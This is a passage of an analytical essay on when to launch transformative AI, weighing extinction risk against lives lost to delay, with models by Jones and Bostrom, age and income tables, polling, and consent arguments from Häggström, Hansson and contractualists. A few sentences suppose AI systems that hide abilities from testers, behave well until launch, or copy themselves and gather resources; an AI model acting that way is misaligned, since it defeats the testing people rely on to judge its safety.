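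The paper's 2020 version linked the danger to consumption. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, Thorstad objected that new technology is a more plausible source of the worst risks. The 2024 version links the danger to technology instead, which answers much of that objection. But its optimistic conclusion still depends on rich societies being able to buy enough safety to keep up with new dangers.

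### Adopting AI gradually while learning about it

Planners can also choose how widely to use a technology that already exists. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy with many sectors, in which society learns over time whether the technology does serious harm. The best policy in this model is to adopt the technology slowly at first and then faster.

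Waiting can be better than adopting a technology at once because some adoption is hard to reverse. Suppose a technology has an 80 percent chance of being harmless and worth $10 billion a year, and a 20 percent chance of doing $30 billion of net damage a year. Adopting it at once is worth $2 billion a year on average. If people would find out within a year which kind it is, but couldn't withdraw it once they had adopted it, they should wait. They would give up an expected $2 billion in the first year, then gain an expected $8 billion a year instead of $2 billion, because they would adopt it only if it was harmless. If they could withdraw it as soon as they found out, they could adopt it right away without risking later losses.

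One of the paper's results is that faster growth can justify slower adoption when the possible damage is large and rises in proportion to the technology's productivity. In that case, a technology that improves quickly can also do much more damage in sectors that can't easily stop using it.

In the model, firms adopt the technology too quickly because they don't bear all the harm they cause. A uniform rule across sectors helps but usually isn't enough, because the potential harm differs between sectors such as advertising and the power grid. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* summarizes the recommended policy as a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions on particular sectors.

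Waiting is less useful if people can learn about a technology's harms only by using it. Gans (2024) studies how fast society should adopt AI when its harms are uncertain. Learning through use is a reason to adopt AI early in some places, and a limited trial can provide much of that information while keeping the damage small. But a trial, like the tests in Bostrom's model, could miss a misaligned system that behaves well until launch.

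### What the planner doesn't see

The planner's answers depend on risk figures that nobody has measured. Jones invented the yearly risks in his first model, and a DT Next article calls the inputs to his 2025 paper "estimates, or guesstimates". His second model calculates how much risk would be acceptable instead of assuming a risk level, but people still need to know the actual risk to use the answer.

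The planner also has no rivals. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show in *Racing to Ruin* that competing firms can push a dangerous technology further than a single firm would.

Jones's models, like Bostrom's, treat a 10 percent chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree, and that accounting for their view could lower the acceptable risk.

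His models also give everyone the same consumption, so they can't distinguish growth that reaches the poor from growth that goes to the rich. With γ = 2, doubling the consumption of someone at half the American average adds 20 times as much welfare as doubling that of someone at ten times the average. If most of the gains from AI went to its owners, the planner should accept much less risk than the tables suggest.

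However, the utility function works badly for the very poor. With the same γ and a value of life taken from the United States, it implies that anyone who consumes less than about $5,700 a year would be better off dead. That is absurd, so these figures are a poor guide to how much risk people in the poorest countries should accept.

Even in richer countries, people would disagree about the gamble. Jones points out that those with low incomes have more reason to accept it. Suppose the yearly risk is 2 percent and γ is 2. People with the average American income would not want the AI to run at all. People with half that income would want to run it for more than five years and accept a total risk of about 10 percent. Both groups face the same AI, so if the planner sides with one, the other has to live with a choice it would have refused.

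## Who pays for delay, and who pays for haste?

Any launch date suits some people better than others. Jones's planner has to favor either average earners or poorer ones, and people's interests differ even more by age and health. An 80-year-old has about a 30 percent chance of dying within five years. A healthy ten-year-old will almost certainly be alive in thirty years, but has far more to lose than the 80-year-old if a launch kills everyone.

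| Group | What they lose if AI comes later | What they risk if AI comes sooner |
|---|---|---|
| The old | Many die before any treatment for ageing exists | The few years they have left, and their families' future |
| The seriously ill | They may miss a cure by months | Little time, and perhaps for a cure that still comes too late |
| The poor | More years of poverty and of deaths from treatable disease | The same chance of death as everyone else, for benefits that may reach them last |
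| Healthy adults in rich countries | A small yearly chance of dying, and often their parents | Decades of good life, and perhaps their jobs |
| Children | Their grandparents, but very little of their own safety | Nearly a whole life |
| People born in the next decades | A somewhat poorer and sicker start in life | Never existing, or growing up under arrangements made in a hurry |
| Distant generations | Almost nothing | Everything |

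The groups overlap, since a child with an untreatable cancer has less time left than most 80-year-olds. The last two rows also raise the question of whether anyone can wrong people not yet conceived, which is not part of the arithmetic below.

### The launch rule by age

Bostrom's rule for the best launch date also works for one person at a time. If safety improves by 10 percent a year, a person gains from launching today instead of waiting when the risk is below

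(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + 0.105),

where m₀ is that person's own chance of dying this year, and m₁ is 0.07 percent, the yearly chance of dying after a successful launch. The death rates below are roughly American ones. The last two columns start from a 50 percent risk and allow for ageing, with the death rate rising by 8 percent a year from age 40.

| Age | Chance of dying this year | Launch today if risk is below | Best wait from 50 percent | Risk at that launch |
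|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 5.5 percent | 34 percent | 2.5 years | 38 percent |
| 60 | 1.2 percent | 10 percent | 9 years | 19 percent |
| 40 | 0.25 percent | 2 percent | 18 years | 8 percent |
| 10 | 0.01 percent | never | 31 years | 2 percent |

When the risk is 34 percent, another year of safety work would raise an 80-year-old's chance of surviving the launch from 66 percent to 69.4 percent. That is a relative improvement of about 5 percent, and the 5.5 percent chance of dying during the year cancels it out. A 40-year-old is much less likely to die while waiting, so the same year of work is clearly worth waiting for. But the risk below which waiting no longer helps rises as the 40-year-old ages, so the best wait ends at a risk of 8 percent rather than 2 percent. By then this person is 58 and has about a 1 percent chance of dying each year.

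The ten-year-old shouldn't want a launch today even if it were perfectly safe, because the model gives everyone the annual death rate of a person in their early twenties after a successful launch, and a ten-year-old's is already lower. The long wait doesn't depend much on this quirk.

No date suits both the old and the middle-aged. If AI launches after 2.5 years, the 80-year-old has a 53 percent chance of living through both the wait and the launch, and the 40-year-old has a 61 percent chance. If it launches after 18 years, the 40-year-old's chance rises to 84 percent and the 80-year-old's falls to about 12. (Death rates climb faster than 8 percent a year past 80, so the real figure would be lower still.)

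Serious illness affects how much risk a person should accept more than age does. Someone whose disease kills 30 percent of patients a year should want a launch at any risk below 74 percent, whatever their age. But only about one in five people that ill would live another five years. If treatments took that long to reach patients after launch, most of the people with the strongest reason to hurry would die before receiving them.

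The differences between age groups also depend on AI being able to reverse ageing. If it could only stop ageing, everyone would keep the death rate they had on the day of the launch. A 40-year-old could then expect about 400 more years after a successful launch today, but only about 370 after one next year. On these assumptions, the 40-year-old should want to launch at any risk below about 42 percent, and the 80-year-old at any risk below about 33 percent. It makes sense for younger adults to be patient only if they expect medicine to reverse the ageing that happens while they wait.

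### Does priority for the worse off favour speed?

If the old and the young want different launch dates, someone has to decide how much each group's interests count. Prioritarians would give extra weight to the old, the sick and the poor. Bostrom thinks this favours an earlier launch, because these groups have less to lose, more to gain and often less time to wait.

People in poor countries tend to die younger, so their young populations can't necessarily wait longer for transformative AI. Bostrom points out that life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest. The gap is much smaller if one compares how many years the people now alive have left, but people in the poorest countries still have fewer.

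For a short delay, however, the right comparison is between annual death rates, because those are what count in the launch rule. A young population can have a low death rate even where lives are short. Japan, with one of the world's oldest populations, loses more than 1 percent of its people each year, while Bangladesh loses well under 1 percent. On that measure, the average Bangladeshi can wait longer than the average Japanese person. So the argument that the poor need transformative AI soon has to rest mainly on how bad their lives are now, rather than on how soon they will die.

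The length of a life may itself affect how well off someone is, and Bostrom considers four ways of counting it.

- **Years remaining.** People with few years left are worse off. This gives extra weight to the old and favours an earlier launch.
- **Years already lived.** People who have lived longer are better off, which favours the young and a later launch. Bostrom rejects this with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. He doesn't think the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just for having lived less so far.
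- **Total lifespan.** People whose whole lives will be shorter are worse off. In rich countries those now around 80 probably have the shortest expected lives, because children will benefit from decades of medical progress and centenarians have already outlived almost everyone. This mostly favours an earlier launch. In poor countries many children die in infancy, and Bostrom isn't sure which way the count would go.
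- **A "full cup".** It is bad to die before about 70, but living much longer adds little. This favours the young and, by Bostrom's own account, a significantly later launch.

The choice of weights can change the answer a great deal. Suppose a population has equal numbers of 40-year-olds and 80-year-olds, and the launch rule uses their average death rate. If everyone counts equally, the population gains from launching once the risk is below 21 percent. That limit rises to 26 percent if the 80-year-olds count double and falls to 15 percent if they count half. If they don't count at all, it is 2 percent, the limit for the 40-year-olds alone.

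Bostrom's way of deciding who is worse off also leaves out a prioritarian reason for caution. He ranks people by how their lives would go without superintelligence, and by that measure an 80-year-old in a rich country may well be worse off than a child. But if a launch fails when the child is ten, the child dies after a much shorter life than the 80-year-old's. Prioritarians who give priority to whoever actually ends up worst off, rather than to whoever has the worst prospects beforehand, will count that child's death very heavily.

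### Fair innings

The fourth way of counting resembles an older idea in medical ethics called "fair innings", which the philosopher John Harris discussed in 1985 and the health economist Alan Williams in 1997. On this view, everyone is entitled to something like a normal lifespan, so a person who dies at 30, unlike one who dies at 85, has missed out on a fair share of life. When health care is scarce, people who haven't yet lived that long should therefore come first.

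The fair innings view counts against launching AI early for the sake of the old. An 80-year-old has already had a normal life, and an early launch would endanger the normal lives of billions of younger people.

Bostrom rejects the view that life stops being valuable at 70. He suspects people find that view plausible because old age now so often brings illness, pain and loneliness, which a superintelligence might cure. Even now, many old people value their remaining time highly. In research he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

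This is a good reply to the "full cup", but not to fair innings. Someone can agree that an extra year is worth as much at 85 as at 25 and still think the 25-year-old should come first if only one of them can have it. Bostrom notes a different problem with fair innings, that the standard is relative to the normal lifespan. If people normally lived to 500, a fair share would presumably be 500 years, and dying at 85 would be a terrible misfortune. So the view gives opposite answers depending on whether one uses the normal lifespan before the launch or after it. Using today's lifespan seems more reasonable when the launch might fail, since nobody yet has a longer life to be deprived of.

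The fair innings view doesn't always favour waiting, though. On this view, the strongest claims belong to people who will die young without help, such as a 30-year-old with cancer or a child with a fatal genetic disease. They have as much reason to want AI soon as any 80-year-old. If AI could save them quickly, the view would support some haste on their behalf, weighed against the danger to other young people. Many of those who would die young live in sub-Saharan Africa, so the case for haste depends a lot on how soon the benefits would get there.

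### When would the poor benefit?

Amodei guesses that half of AI's health benefits might reach the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years, assuming an enormous effort. Without that effort, old people in rich countries will probably get rejuvenation treatments first. They may have few years left, but in most other respects they are among the best-off people who have ever lived.

Slow delivery postpones what the poor lose from a delay without reducing it, but the poor may also benefit much less from AI. Suppose a person with 40 years left gains only ten more from the launch, through better medicine and a higher income, and never gets the treatment for ageing. For them, launching now is better than never launching only if the risk is below 20 percent, compared with 97 percent for someone who gets 1,400 years. If they could wait for a safer system, they should accept much less risk.

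Prioritarians also have an easier way to help. Kruk and colleagues attributed millions of deaths a year to a lack of health care that rich countries already provide, and governments could pay for that care without putting anyone's life at risk. A person who cites the world's poor as a reason to hurry towards superintelligence should want this at least as much. Their argument may still be sincere and correct, since rich countries have had decades to pay for such care and mostly haven't, and AI might make it cheap enough to provide anyway.

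### Jobs, wealth and power

Haste can harm people even if nothing catastrophic happens, and the most familiar fear is about work. When Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 American adults in June, 71 percent said AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024. The losses so far look small. Stanford researchers cited in GZERO Media's *Welcome to the new digital divide* found that employment fell by 0.2 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI in the year to June 2026 and grew by 0.6 percent in the least exposed.

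The speed at which AI takes over an occupation affects how many people lose a job they already have. If careers last 40 years, about 2.5 percent of workers retire each year. Retirement would then account for about an eighth of the lost jobs if the takeover happened within five years, and half if it took twenty. The remaining workers would have to find other work, so a slower pace protects workers directly. A halt followed by an equally sudden change would only postpone the job losses, unless governments used the time to prepare.

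Workers in rich countries would probably feel this first. According to World Bank research, generative AI could automate about 4.5 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and over 14 percent in advanced economies, presumably because fewer people in poorer countries work in offices. Haste is therefore less dangerous for workers in poor countries in the short run, but in the longer run it could hurt them more. Several countries have grown richer by selling cheap factory or call-centre labour to the rest of the world, and that would stop working if machines became cheaper still. Governments of poor countries also have less money to support people who lose their jobs.

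If AI does most of the work, most of the income goes to whoever owns it. People who live on wages could end up worse off in a much richer economy, while those who own shares in AI companies could become extraordinarily wealthy. Taxes could spread the gains, but voters and governments need time to agree on them, and the owners would be harder to tax once they had become very powerful. Ordinary people have some influence over their rulers partly because rulers need workers and soldiers. An early launch could remove that need before another safeguard was in place. But Bostrom warns that delay could also concentrate power in a few hands, because a pause with an exemption for national security could push AI work into the military, where there would be less public oversight.

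About four-fifths of people live outside the United States and China, where nearly all the leading AI companies are based. People in Nigeria or Brazil face the same chance of death from a failed launch as people in California, but they can't vote for the governments that regulate it and have no guaranteed share of the benefits. In the same June survey, Pew Research Center found that 51 percent of Americans expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries.

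### Do the old and the poor want AI sooner?

Most Americans, including older ones, think AI is advancing too quickly. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 adults from February, in which 63 percent said AI was advancing too quickly, 19 percent said the pace was about right, 2 percent said it was too slow and 16 percent weren't sure. The share saying "too quickly" was between 61 and 65 percent in every age group, a spread small enough to be chance.

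Other polls do show a difference between age groups, but not always in the same direction. In an Economist/YouGov poll of 1,549 adult citizens in May 2026, 79 percent of people aged 65 and over thought AI development was moving too fast, compared with 64 percent of those under 30 (YouGov, 2026). An AP-NORC poll in September found the reverse, with 70 percent of those under 30 saying "too fast" compared with 60 percent of those 60 and older, according to *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026).

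The wording may explain some of this. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll in which 1,001 registered voters had to choose between careful development to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development, but voters over 65 were more likely than those under 30 to choose rapid development. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports a poll from a month later in which 1,005 voters were asked about the pace of AI use without being given that choice. This time, voters over 65 were more likely than those under 30 to say the pace was too fast. Some older voters may want to stay ahead of China but have no other reason to want AI sooner.

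Poorer Americans also expect less from AI than richer ones. In Pew's February survey, Gottfried and colleagues found that 17 percent of people with lower incomes thought AI would affect them personally for the better over the next 20 years, and 32 percent for the worse. Among people with upper incomes, 34 percent expected to be affected for the better and 24 percent for the worse. In the May poll, YouGov found that 56 percent of people with family incomes under $50,000 were somewhat or very worried about AI replacing jobs they relied on, compared with 47 percent of those with higher incomes. Neither question was about pace, but the answers give little sign that poorer Americans expect to gain the most from speed.

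People in poorer countries are much more enthusiastic about AI than people in richer ones. In Pew Research Center's 25-country survey, *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), half of Americans but only 19 percent of Indians were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* found that people in emerging economies trusted AI more and were more likely to think its benefits outweighed its risks, even after allowing for differences in age and education. In a 2026 survey of 1,864 people aged 18 to 35 in ten African and South Asian countries, nearly 80 percent expected AI to improve their education (Stuff, 2026).

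These surveys of other countries come closest to supporting the claim that the worse off want speed. But they cover AI in general, mostly tools people can already use. Liking a chatbot that helps with schoolwork is very different from accepting a 20 percent chance of death in return for a much longer life.

The same caution applies to the American polls. The respondents weren't choosing a launch date for a superintelligence that might cure ageing, and most had probably never considered the possibility. Bostrom points out that people's stated preferences may differ from their own interests, because they may care about their grandchildren or judge the risks differently. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos in which a third of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction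 from the growth of AI.

Hope for new medicine doesn't seem to change people's minds about the pace of AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a September survey of 2,051 adults, found some optimism about medical discoveries and very little support for stopping AI completely, but most people wanted it to slow down. None of these polls reported separate results for the seriously ill, who have the most reason to oppose a slowdown.

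## May developers put everyone at risk without their consent?

The old and the young may want different launch dates, but AI companies have asked neither group. On a rights-based view, launching without their consent could be a serious wrong even if it would be good for people on average. Häggström (2025) makes this case in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* with a story about a taxi. A passenger is riding with two close relatives when a bridge ahead starts to lift for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

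Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was about to release GPT-5. Nobody knows the probability that a new model will cause a catastrophe, far more is at stake than in the taxi, and Altman, unlike the driver, doesn't ask the people who would bear the risk. Häggström thinks all three differences give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver.

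The difference in stakes is less clear-cut than he suggests. For a passenger with 40 years left, a 1 percent chance of death takes away about five months of expected life, so jumping the bridge to save five minutes is clearly not worth it. A successful superintelligence might give people centuries more life. The analogy would be closer if the passengers were dying and the driver were rushing them to hospital. He would then have a much better reason to jump, but he would still have no excuse for not asking them first.

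Häggström puts the current risk in the double-digit percentages. He accepts that others may dispute this, but thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a system. An example in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) supports him. Someone who has carefully checked a revolver may say they know it is empty and still refuse to let anybody point it at their head and pull the trigger, since it makes sense to demand better evidence when a mistake would be fatal.

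Häggström doesn't believe current safety tests can provide this evidence. Testers can't try everything that users will do with a model, a deceptive model could hide its abilities, and the testers have to use it before anyone knows it is safe. He compares OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023 with the first nuclear test in 1945. Some physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought this very unlikely, but three of them still called further work "highly desirable" in a report dated 1946. OpenAI likewise concluded that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources on its own, called for more research, and released it.

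Neither decision ended in catastrophe, but that doesn't show that either was right. In another of Hansson's examples, a bridge has a 50 percent chance of collapsing when a heavy transport crosses it, and an engineer who leaves it unreinforced acts wrongly even if it holds.

### Two percent at a time

Nobody can demand zero risk. Häggström wouldn't object to a 10⁻³⁰ chance of catastrophe, since merely crossing a street probably carries a greater risk of starting a chain of events that ends in one. One in a million is harder to accept, because with 8 billion people alive it amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He doesn't name his own limit, but warns against applying any limit to one release at a time. If a 2 percent risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6 too, and for each new version of Claude and Gemini. The chance that humanity survives 35 such releases is

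0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49,

so extinction is slightly more likely than not. To keep the total risk at 2 percent, each of the 35 releases could carry a risk of only about 0.06 percent, or one in 1,700.

This calculation treats the releases as independent, but they might not be. Suppose every company uses the same alignment method, there is a 2 percent chance that it doesn't work, and the first release will show whether it does. Then the total risk after 35 releases is still 2 percent. Or suppose there is a 50 percent chance that every release carries a 4 percent risk, and a 50 percent chance that none carries any. The first release still has a 2 percent risk, but the total over 35 releases is 38 percent, because each safe release makes it more likely that the rest are safe too.

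But developers can't rely much on this. A long run of safe releases may be weak evidence about the first system that is able to take over. If the risk grows with each new level of capability, the total could be well above 51 percent.

### The Faust parameter

The 2 percent figure comes from *Should GPT exist?*, a February 2023 essay by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. He defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02".

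Häggström uses the term more broadly, for the risk of extinction that someone would accept from continued AI development. The original term covers only the risk they would accept for knowledge, and a person willing to risk 2 percent for that might risk more if it also came with a cure for cancer. Aaronson explained in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* that the original term also doesn't describe the actual danger, which he estimated separately. He put the chance that the AI race would play a central part in human extinction at about 2 percent, and the chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity at about the same or higher. Even before AI, he had thought an existential catastrophe this century much more likely than 2 percent.

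The Faust parameter leaves out the option of waiting. If ten years of safety work would bring the same answers at a risk of 0.5 percent, even someone with a parameter of 2 percent might refuse to run a 2 percent risk now. The parameter also treats the answers as a single package, though they are arriving one by one. *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson 2026) lists results from AI as of September 2026, when it had solved many long-standing problems in mathematics, including a version of the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. People already have those answers, so they are no reason to accept further risk. Aaronson had also become far more worried. He wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge facing civilization, but he gave no new figure for his Faust parameter.

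The largest gap is that a Faust parameter describes only one person's attitude to risk. Aaronson may be willing to risk 2 percent, but that doesn't entitle him to impose the risk on someone whose limit is 0.1 percent. If developers adopted the median person's limit, up to half of humanity would face more risk than they were willing to accept.

### Why not give everyone a veto?

Hansson shows why requiring everyone's consent fails as a way to respect everyone's limit. If each person could veto any risk that others impose, you could stop me from driving through your town, and I could stop you from heating your house with coal. The result would be "a society of stalemates". Häggström accepts that requiring unanimous consent to superintelligence would amount to a ban. He also cites Hansson's view that anything less than a veto shouldn't be called informed consent, because without a veto, people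 can't opt out.

Setting a threshold for acceptable risk doesn't solve the problem. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a probability of harm could be and still violate someone's rights. If any probability above zero did, ordinary life would be impossible, but rights theories don't seem to justify a higher cutoff, such as one in a million. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia entry, adds that a cutoff chosen without considering the benefits is implausible.

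Aaronson instead points out that nobody gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to introduce the printing press, electric power or the Internet, which all caused huge upheavals. He also asks by what right anyone could now take AI away from the people who use it. This is a good answer to someone who objects to upheaval itself, but it doesn't help much with the risk of extinction, because none of those earlier technologies risked everyone's lives.

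Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, tries to balance people's right not to be put at risk of significant harm without sufficient reason against their limited right to do things that are risky for others. Banning all driving would take away too much freedom, but a general permission to launch superintelligence would protect everyone else's lives too little. On this approach, developers would need a sufficient reason to launch it.

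Hansson looks for such a reason by revising a rule step by step. He first considers allowing a risk whenever someone gains more than others stand to lose. That would let a factory poison its neighbours for the benefit of distant customers. Requiring a net benefit for the person at risk would protect the neighbours, but it would also forbid most traffic, since a stranger's car trip does nothing for the people it endangers. He therefore considers whole systems of risk. I accept the danger from your driving because you accept the danger from mine, and we both gain from being able to drive. But a system could leave one class with most of the danger and little of the gain, so he adds a requirement of fairness. The final rule allows putting someone at risk only as part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to their advantage.

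Bostrom's calculation of average life expectancy can satisfy only the first of these rules. The last rule also requires that a launch benefit each person it endangers and that the benefits be shared fairly. If only one person in ten got the rejuvenation treatment, the launch would clearly fail that rule. A credible guarantee of treatment for everyone would make the launch much easier to defend, and companies could start arranging that guarantee before they have the technology.

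The danger would be shared unusually equally, because a failed launch would kill the developers along with everyone else. By contrast, Hansson describes a gas leak that managers can stop either by sending in a repairman, who has a 90 percent chance of dying, or by venting the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1 percent chance of dying. Sending the repairman means fewer expected deaths, 0.9 instead of 10, but it puts nearly all the danger on one man. The developers would be treating others as they treat themselves, except that only the developers would have chosen the risk.

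### Majorities, elections and payments

In his 2026 reply to Bostrom, Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. He asks for approval from "a solid majority of the world's population" before anyone builds superintelligence. That would be far more legitimate than a decision by one company's board. But if 60 percent of 8.3 billion people agreed, the launch would still endanger the 3.3 billion who hadn't. Young children, who have the most years to lose, couldn't vote.

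His 2025 paper calls for democratic elections in which campaigns centre on AI risk and voters understand it. Through elections, people can change course later and help shape the plan instead of only accepting or rejecting what a company proposes. But a launch that goes wrong can't be reversed at the next election, and people in other countries can't vote in American elections.

Developers could also try to justify the risk by paying people. According to *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, people often treat compensation as necessary to justify everyday risky activities. Victims normally receive it after the harm, but nobody would be left to pay after extinction, so developers would have to pay everyone in advance for the risk itself. People who couldn't refuse the payment still wouldn't have consented. At the American value of life that Jones uses, the payment for a 1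 percent risk would be $100,000 per person.

The last substitute is hypothetical agreement, in which a risk is acceptable if people would agree to it under fair conditions, for instance without knowing their own age or wealth. Hansson objects that even if these conditions removed selfish disagreements, people could still disagree about how to gamble. Someone who maximises expected years of life might accept a 20 percent risk of extinction, while someone who wants to avoid the worst outcome would refuse.

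### A gamble in everyone's interest

Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, ask whether an act fits principles that no one could reasonably reject. Each person may object only to how a principle affects them personally, so many small benefits can't add up to outweigh one person's grave loss. *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen 2019) explains that contractualists disagree about when to assess these objections. On the *ex ante* view, people object to their prospects before the outcome is known, and less likely harms count for less. On the *ex post* view, they object to what actually happens to them.

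The philosopher Johann Frick illustrates the difference with a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. The first vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of full health and a 0.1 percent chance of death. Beforehand, every child has better prospects with the second vaccine, and most people would choose it. Afterwards, about 1,000 children are dead, and their objection is stronger than that of any child with a paralysed leg, so the *ex post* view favours the first.

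But the *ex ante* view can permit terrible things, such as a rule that lets doctors experiment on a few randomly chosen people against their will. Such a rule might improve everyone's prospects if the research saved enough lives. Scanlon originally rejected the *ex ante* view because of rules like this.

A launch passes the *ex ante* test only if it improves each person's prospects, and even then someone may have a strong objection to its timing. Suppose the risk is 20 percent now and would fall to 7 percent after ten years of safety work. With the death rates used earlier, waiting raises a ten-year-old's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch from 80 to about 93 percent, but lowers an 80-year-old's from 80 to about 40 percent. If both would get the same very long life, waiting would reduce the 80-year-old's prospects more than it would improve the child's. A contractualist who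 looks only at prospects might therefore favour speed. But nobody could justify the launch in this way to people who would gain only a few extra years from AI.

The *ex post* view is harder to apply, because nobody is certain to lose. Among a million vaccinated children, some will almost certainly die, and *ex post* contractualists argue that their objection should count in full even though no one yet knows who they are. With AI, either everyone survives the launch or everyone dies, so a 0.1 percent risk means a 99.9 percent chance of no victims. That makes the gamble look easier to justify than the vaccine, although most people would surely find a chance of extinction more alarming. Contractualists can't easily explain this alarm, because they count only losses to particular people and not the end of humanity as such.

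Two newer versions are less favourable to the gamble. Suikkanen lets people object both to the harm they suffer and to the risks they had to live under, so they could have a complaint even after a successful launch. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting objections by the objective risk instead of by a probability that reflects our ignorance. This could matter a great deal for AI, because a finished system may already be misaligned, in which case a developer's estimate of a 10 percent risk mostly reflects what the developer doesn't know. If launching that system would almost certainly kill everyone, people's objections to the launch would keep nearly their full force.

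Bostrom's comparison with risky heart surgery fits the *ex ante* view well, since the operation improves the patient's prospects. But a surgeon who operated on a competent patient against her will would wrong her even if he was right about her prospects and she recovered. Surgeons sometimes operate on unconscious people without consent because they can't ask for it. Developers can seek consent, at least through governments and votes, but they can't let each person choose separately. Medicine, by contrast, typically involves one patient at a time, as Asveld (2006) notes in *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice*.

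Someone who favors building transformative AI quickly could say that people misjudge their own interests and would thank the developers later. Häggström calls this paternalism. He doesn't oppose all paternalism, but he rejects exposing everyone to a 95 percent risk of being killed for the chance of much longer lives.

### Precaution on both sides

People who want to slow AI down often appeal to the precautionary principle. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) defines it as the principle that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone precautions when an action threatens serious or irreversible harm. Some versions don't require an estimate of the risk, and according to Oxford University Press' *Risk and uncertainty*, it is enough to establish that some sufficiently bad outcome may occur. Klotz thinks the principle requires developers of artificial general intelligence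 to show that the risks are manageable, instead of requiring critics to show that they aren't. He doesn't think it rules out the technology.

The usual reply is that the status quo is dangerous too, since AI might prevent a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. If the mere possibility of catastrophe justifies precautions, the same principle can be used to demand that AI arrive sooner. Aaronson gives the example of campaigners against nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s. They were sure they were preventing disaster, but by making nuclear power more expensive they increased the world's reliance on fossil fuels and worsened climate change.

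Klotz says the most compelling objection to his argument is that intelligence could prevent extinction. He answers that this is speculative, and that humans have so far created new dangers faster than they have learned to control them. His answer gives a reason to doubt that AI would make the world safer overall, but it doesn't show that waiting is safe.

We therefore can't use the principle to choose a launch date without estimating the dangers on each side. Häggström's narrower demand is easier to defend. Developers know more about their systems than anyone else and stand to make a fortune from them, so it is reasonable to expect them to produce the evidence. But if waiting is dangerous too, they should have to show that launching now is safer than waiting another year, rather than that the risk is "small".

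### Who should set the pace?

The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence made strong public support a condition for lifting the ban. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on June 2, 2026, also says that no single lab, company or interest group should decide the pace of AI, and that the decision belongs to democratic processes informed by a good understanding of the technology and its risks.

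The detailed proposals give elected governments less power than this suggests. OpenAI wants Congress to strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests advanced AI, and eventually to make its evaluations compulsory before the most capable models are released. CAISI could recommend safety measures, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The company would still decide whether to release the model, though it would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff or hardware, the company could release the model without penalty.

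There are practical reasons for this. A new agency might be slow or make bad decisions, and OpenAI says that CAISI should take on more responsibilities as it becomes able to handle them. CAISI's findings could also persuade Congress to slow development down. But until Congress acted, companies could keep releasing models by default. Häggström wants the opposite default, with no release until the developer has shown that the risk is small.

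In its blueprint, OpenAI wants Congress to build on laws already passed in California, New York and Illinois, with published safety plans, yearly independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. Federal law would then override state rules on the same dangers, so states couldn't set stricter limits even if their voters wanted them. The blueprint also proposes shared safety standards and cooperation between democratic governments, but it wouldn't give people outside the United States a vote on whether an American company may launch an AI system.

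## Does delaying AI wrong those who die waiting?

A government that stops companies from launching superintelligence also makes a choice for people who never agreed to it, and some of them will die of diseases the AI might have cured. Andreessen makes this complaint bluntly in his manifesto, which Fortune quotes. "Any deceleration of AI will cost lives," he wrote, before calling such deaths "a form of murder".

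The prediction that delaying AI will cost lives could be wrong if slower development prevents a catastrophe. Even if it is right, it doesn't follow that delay is murder. Murder normally means killing someone on purpose, whereas people who want to delay AI are trying to prevent deaths. They may foresee that some people will die waiting, but we don't call government ministers murderers for letting people drive at 70 miles an hour, even though they foresee that some will die as a result.

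A delay can still be wrong without being murder. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, makes the more careful claim that slowing AI would impose "massive, concrete harms on people alive today". He would accept a year's delay if it lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. He would not accept a decade's delay for one percentage point, because he thinks nearly a billion people would die in that decade whom AI might have saved. (That is too high for a decade starting in 2027, when UN projections imply about 700 million deaths from all causes.)

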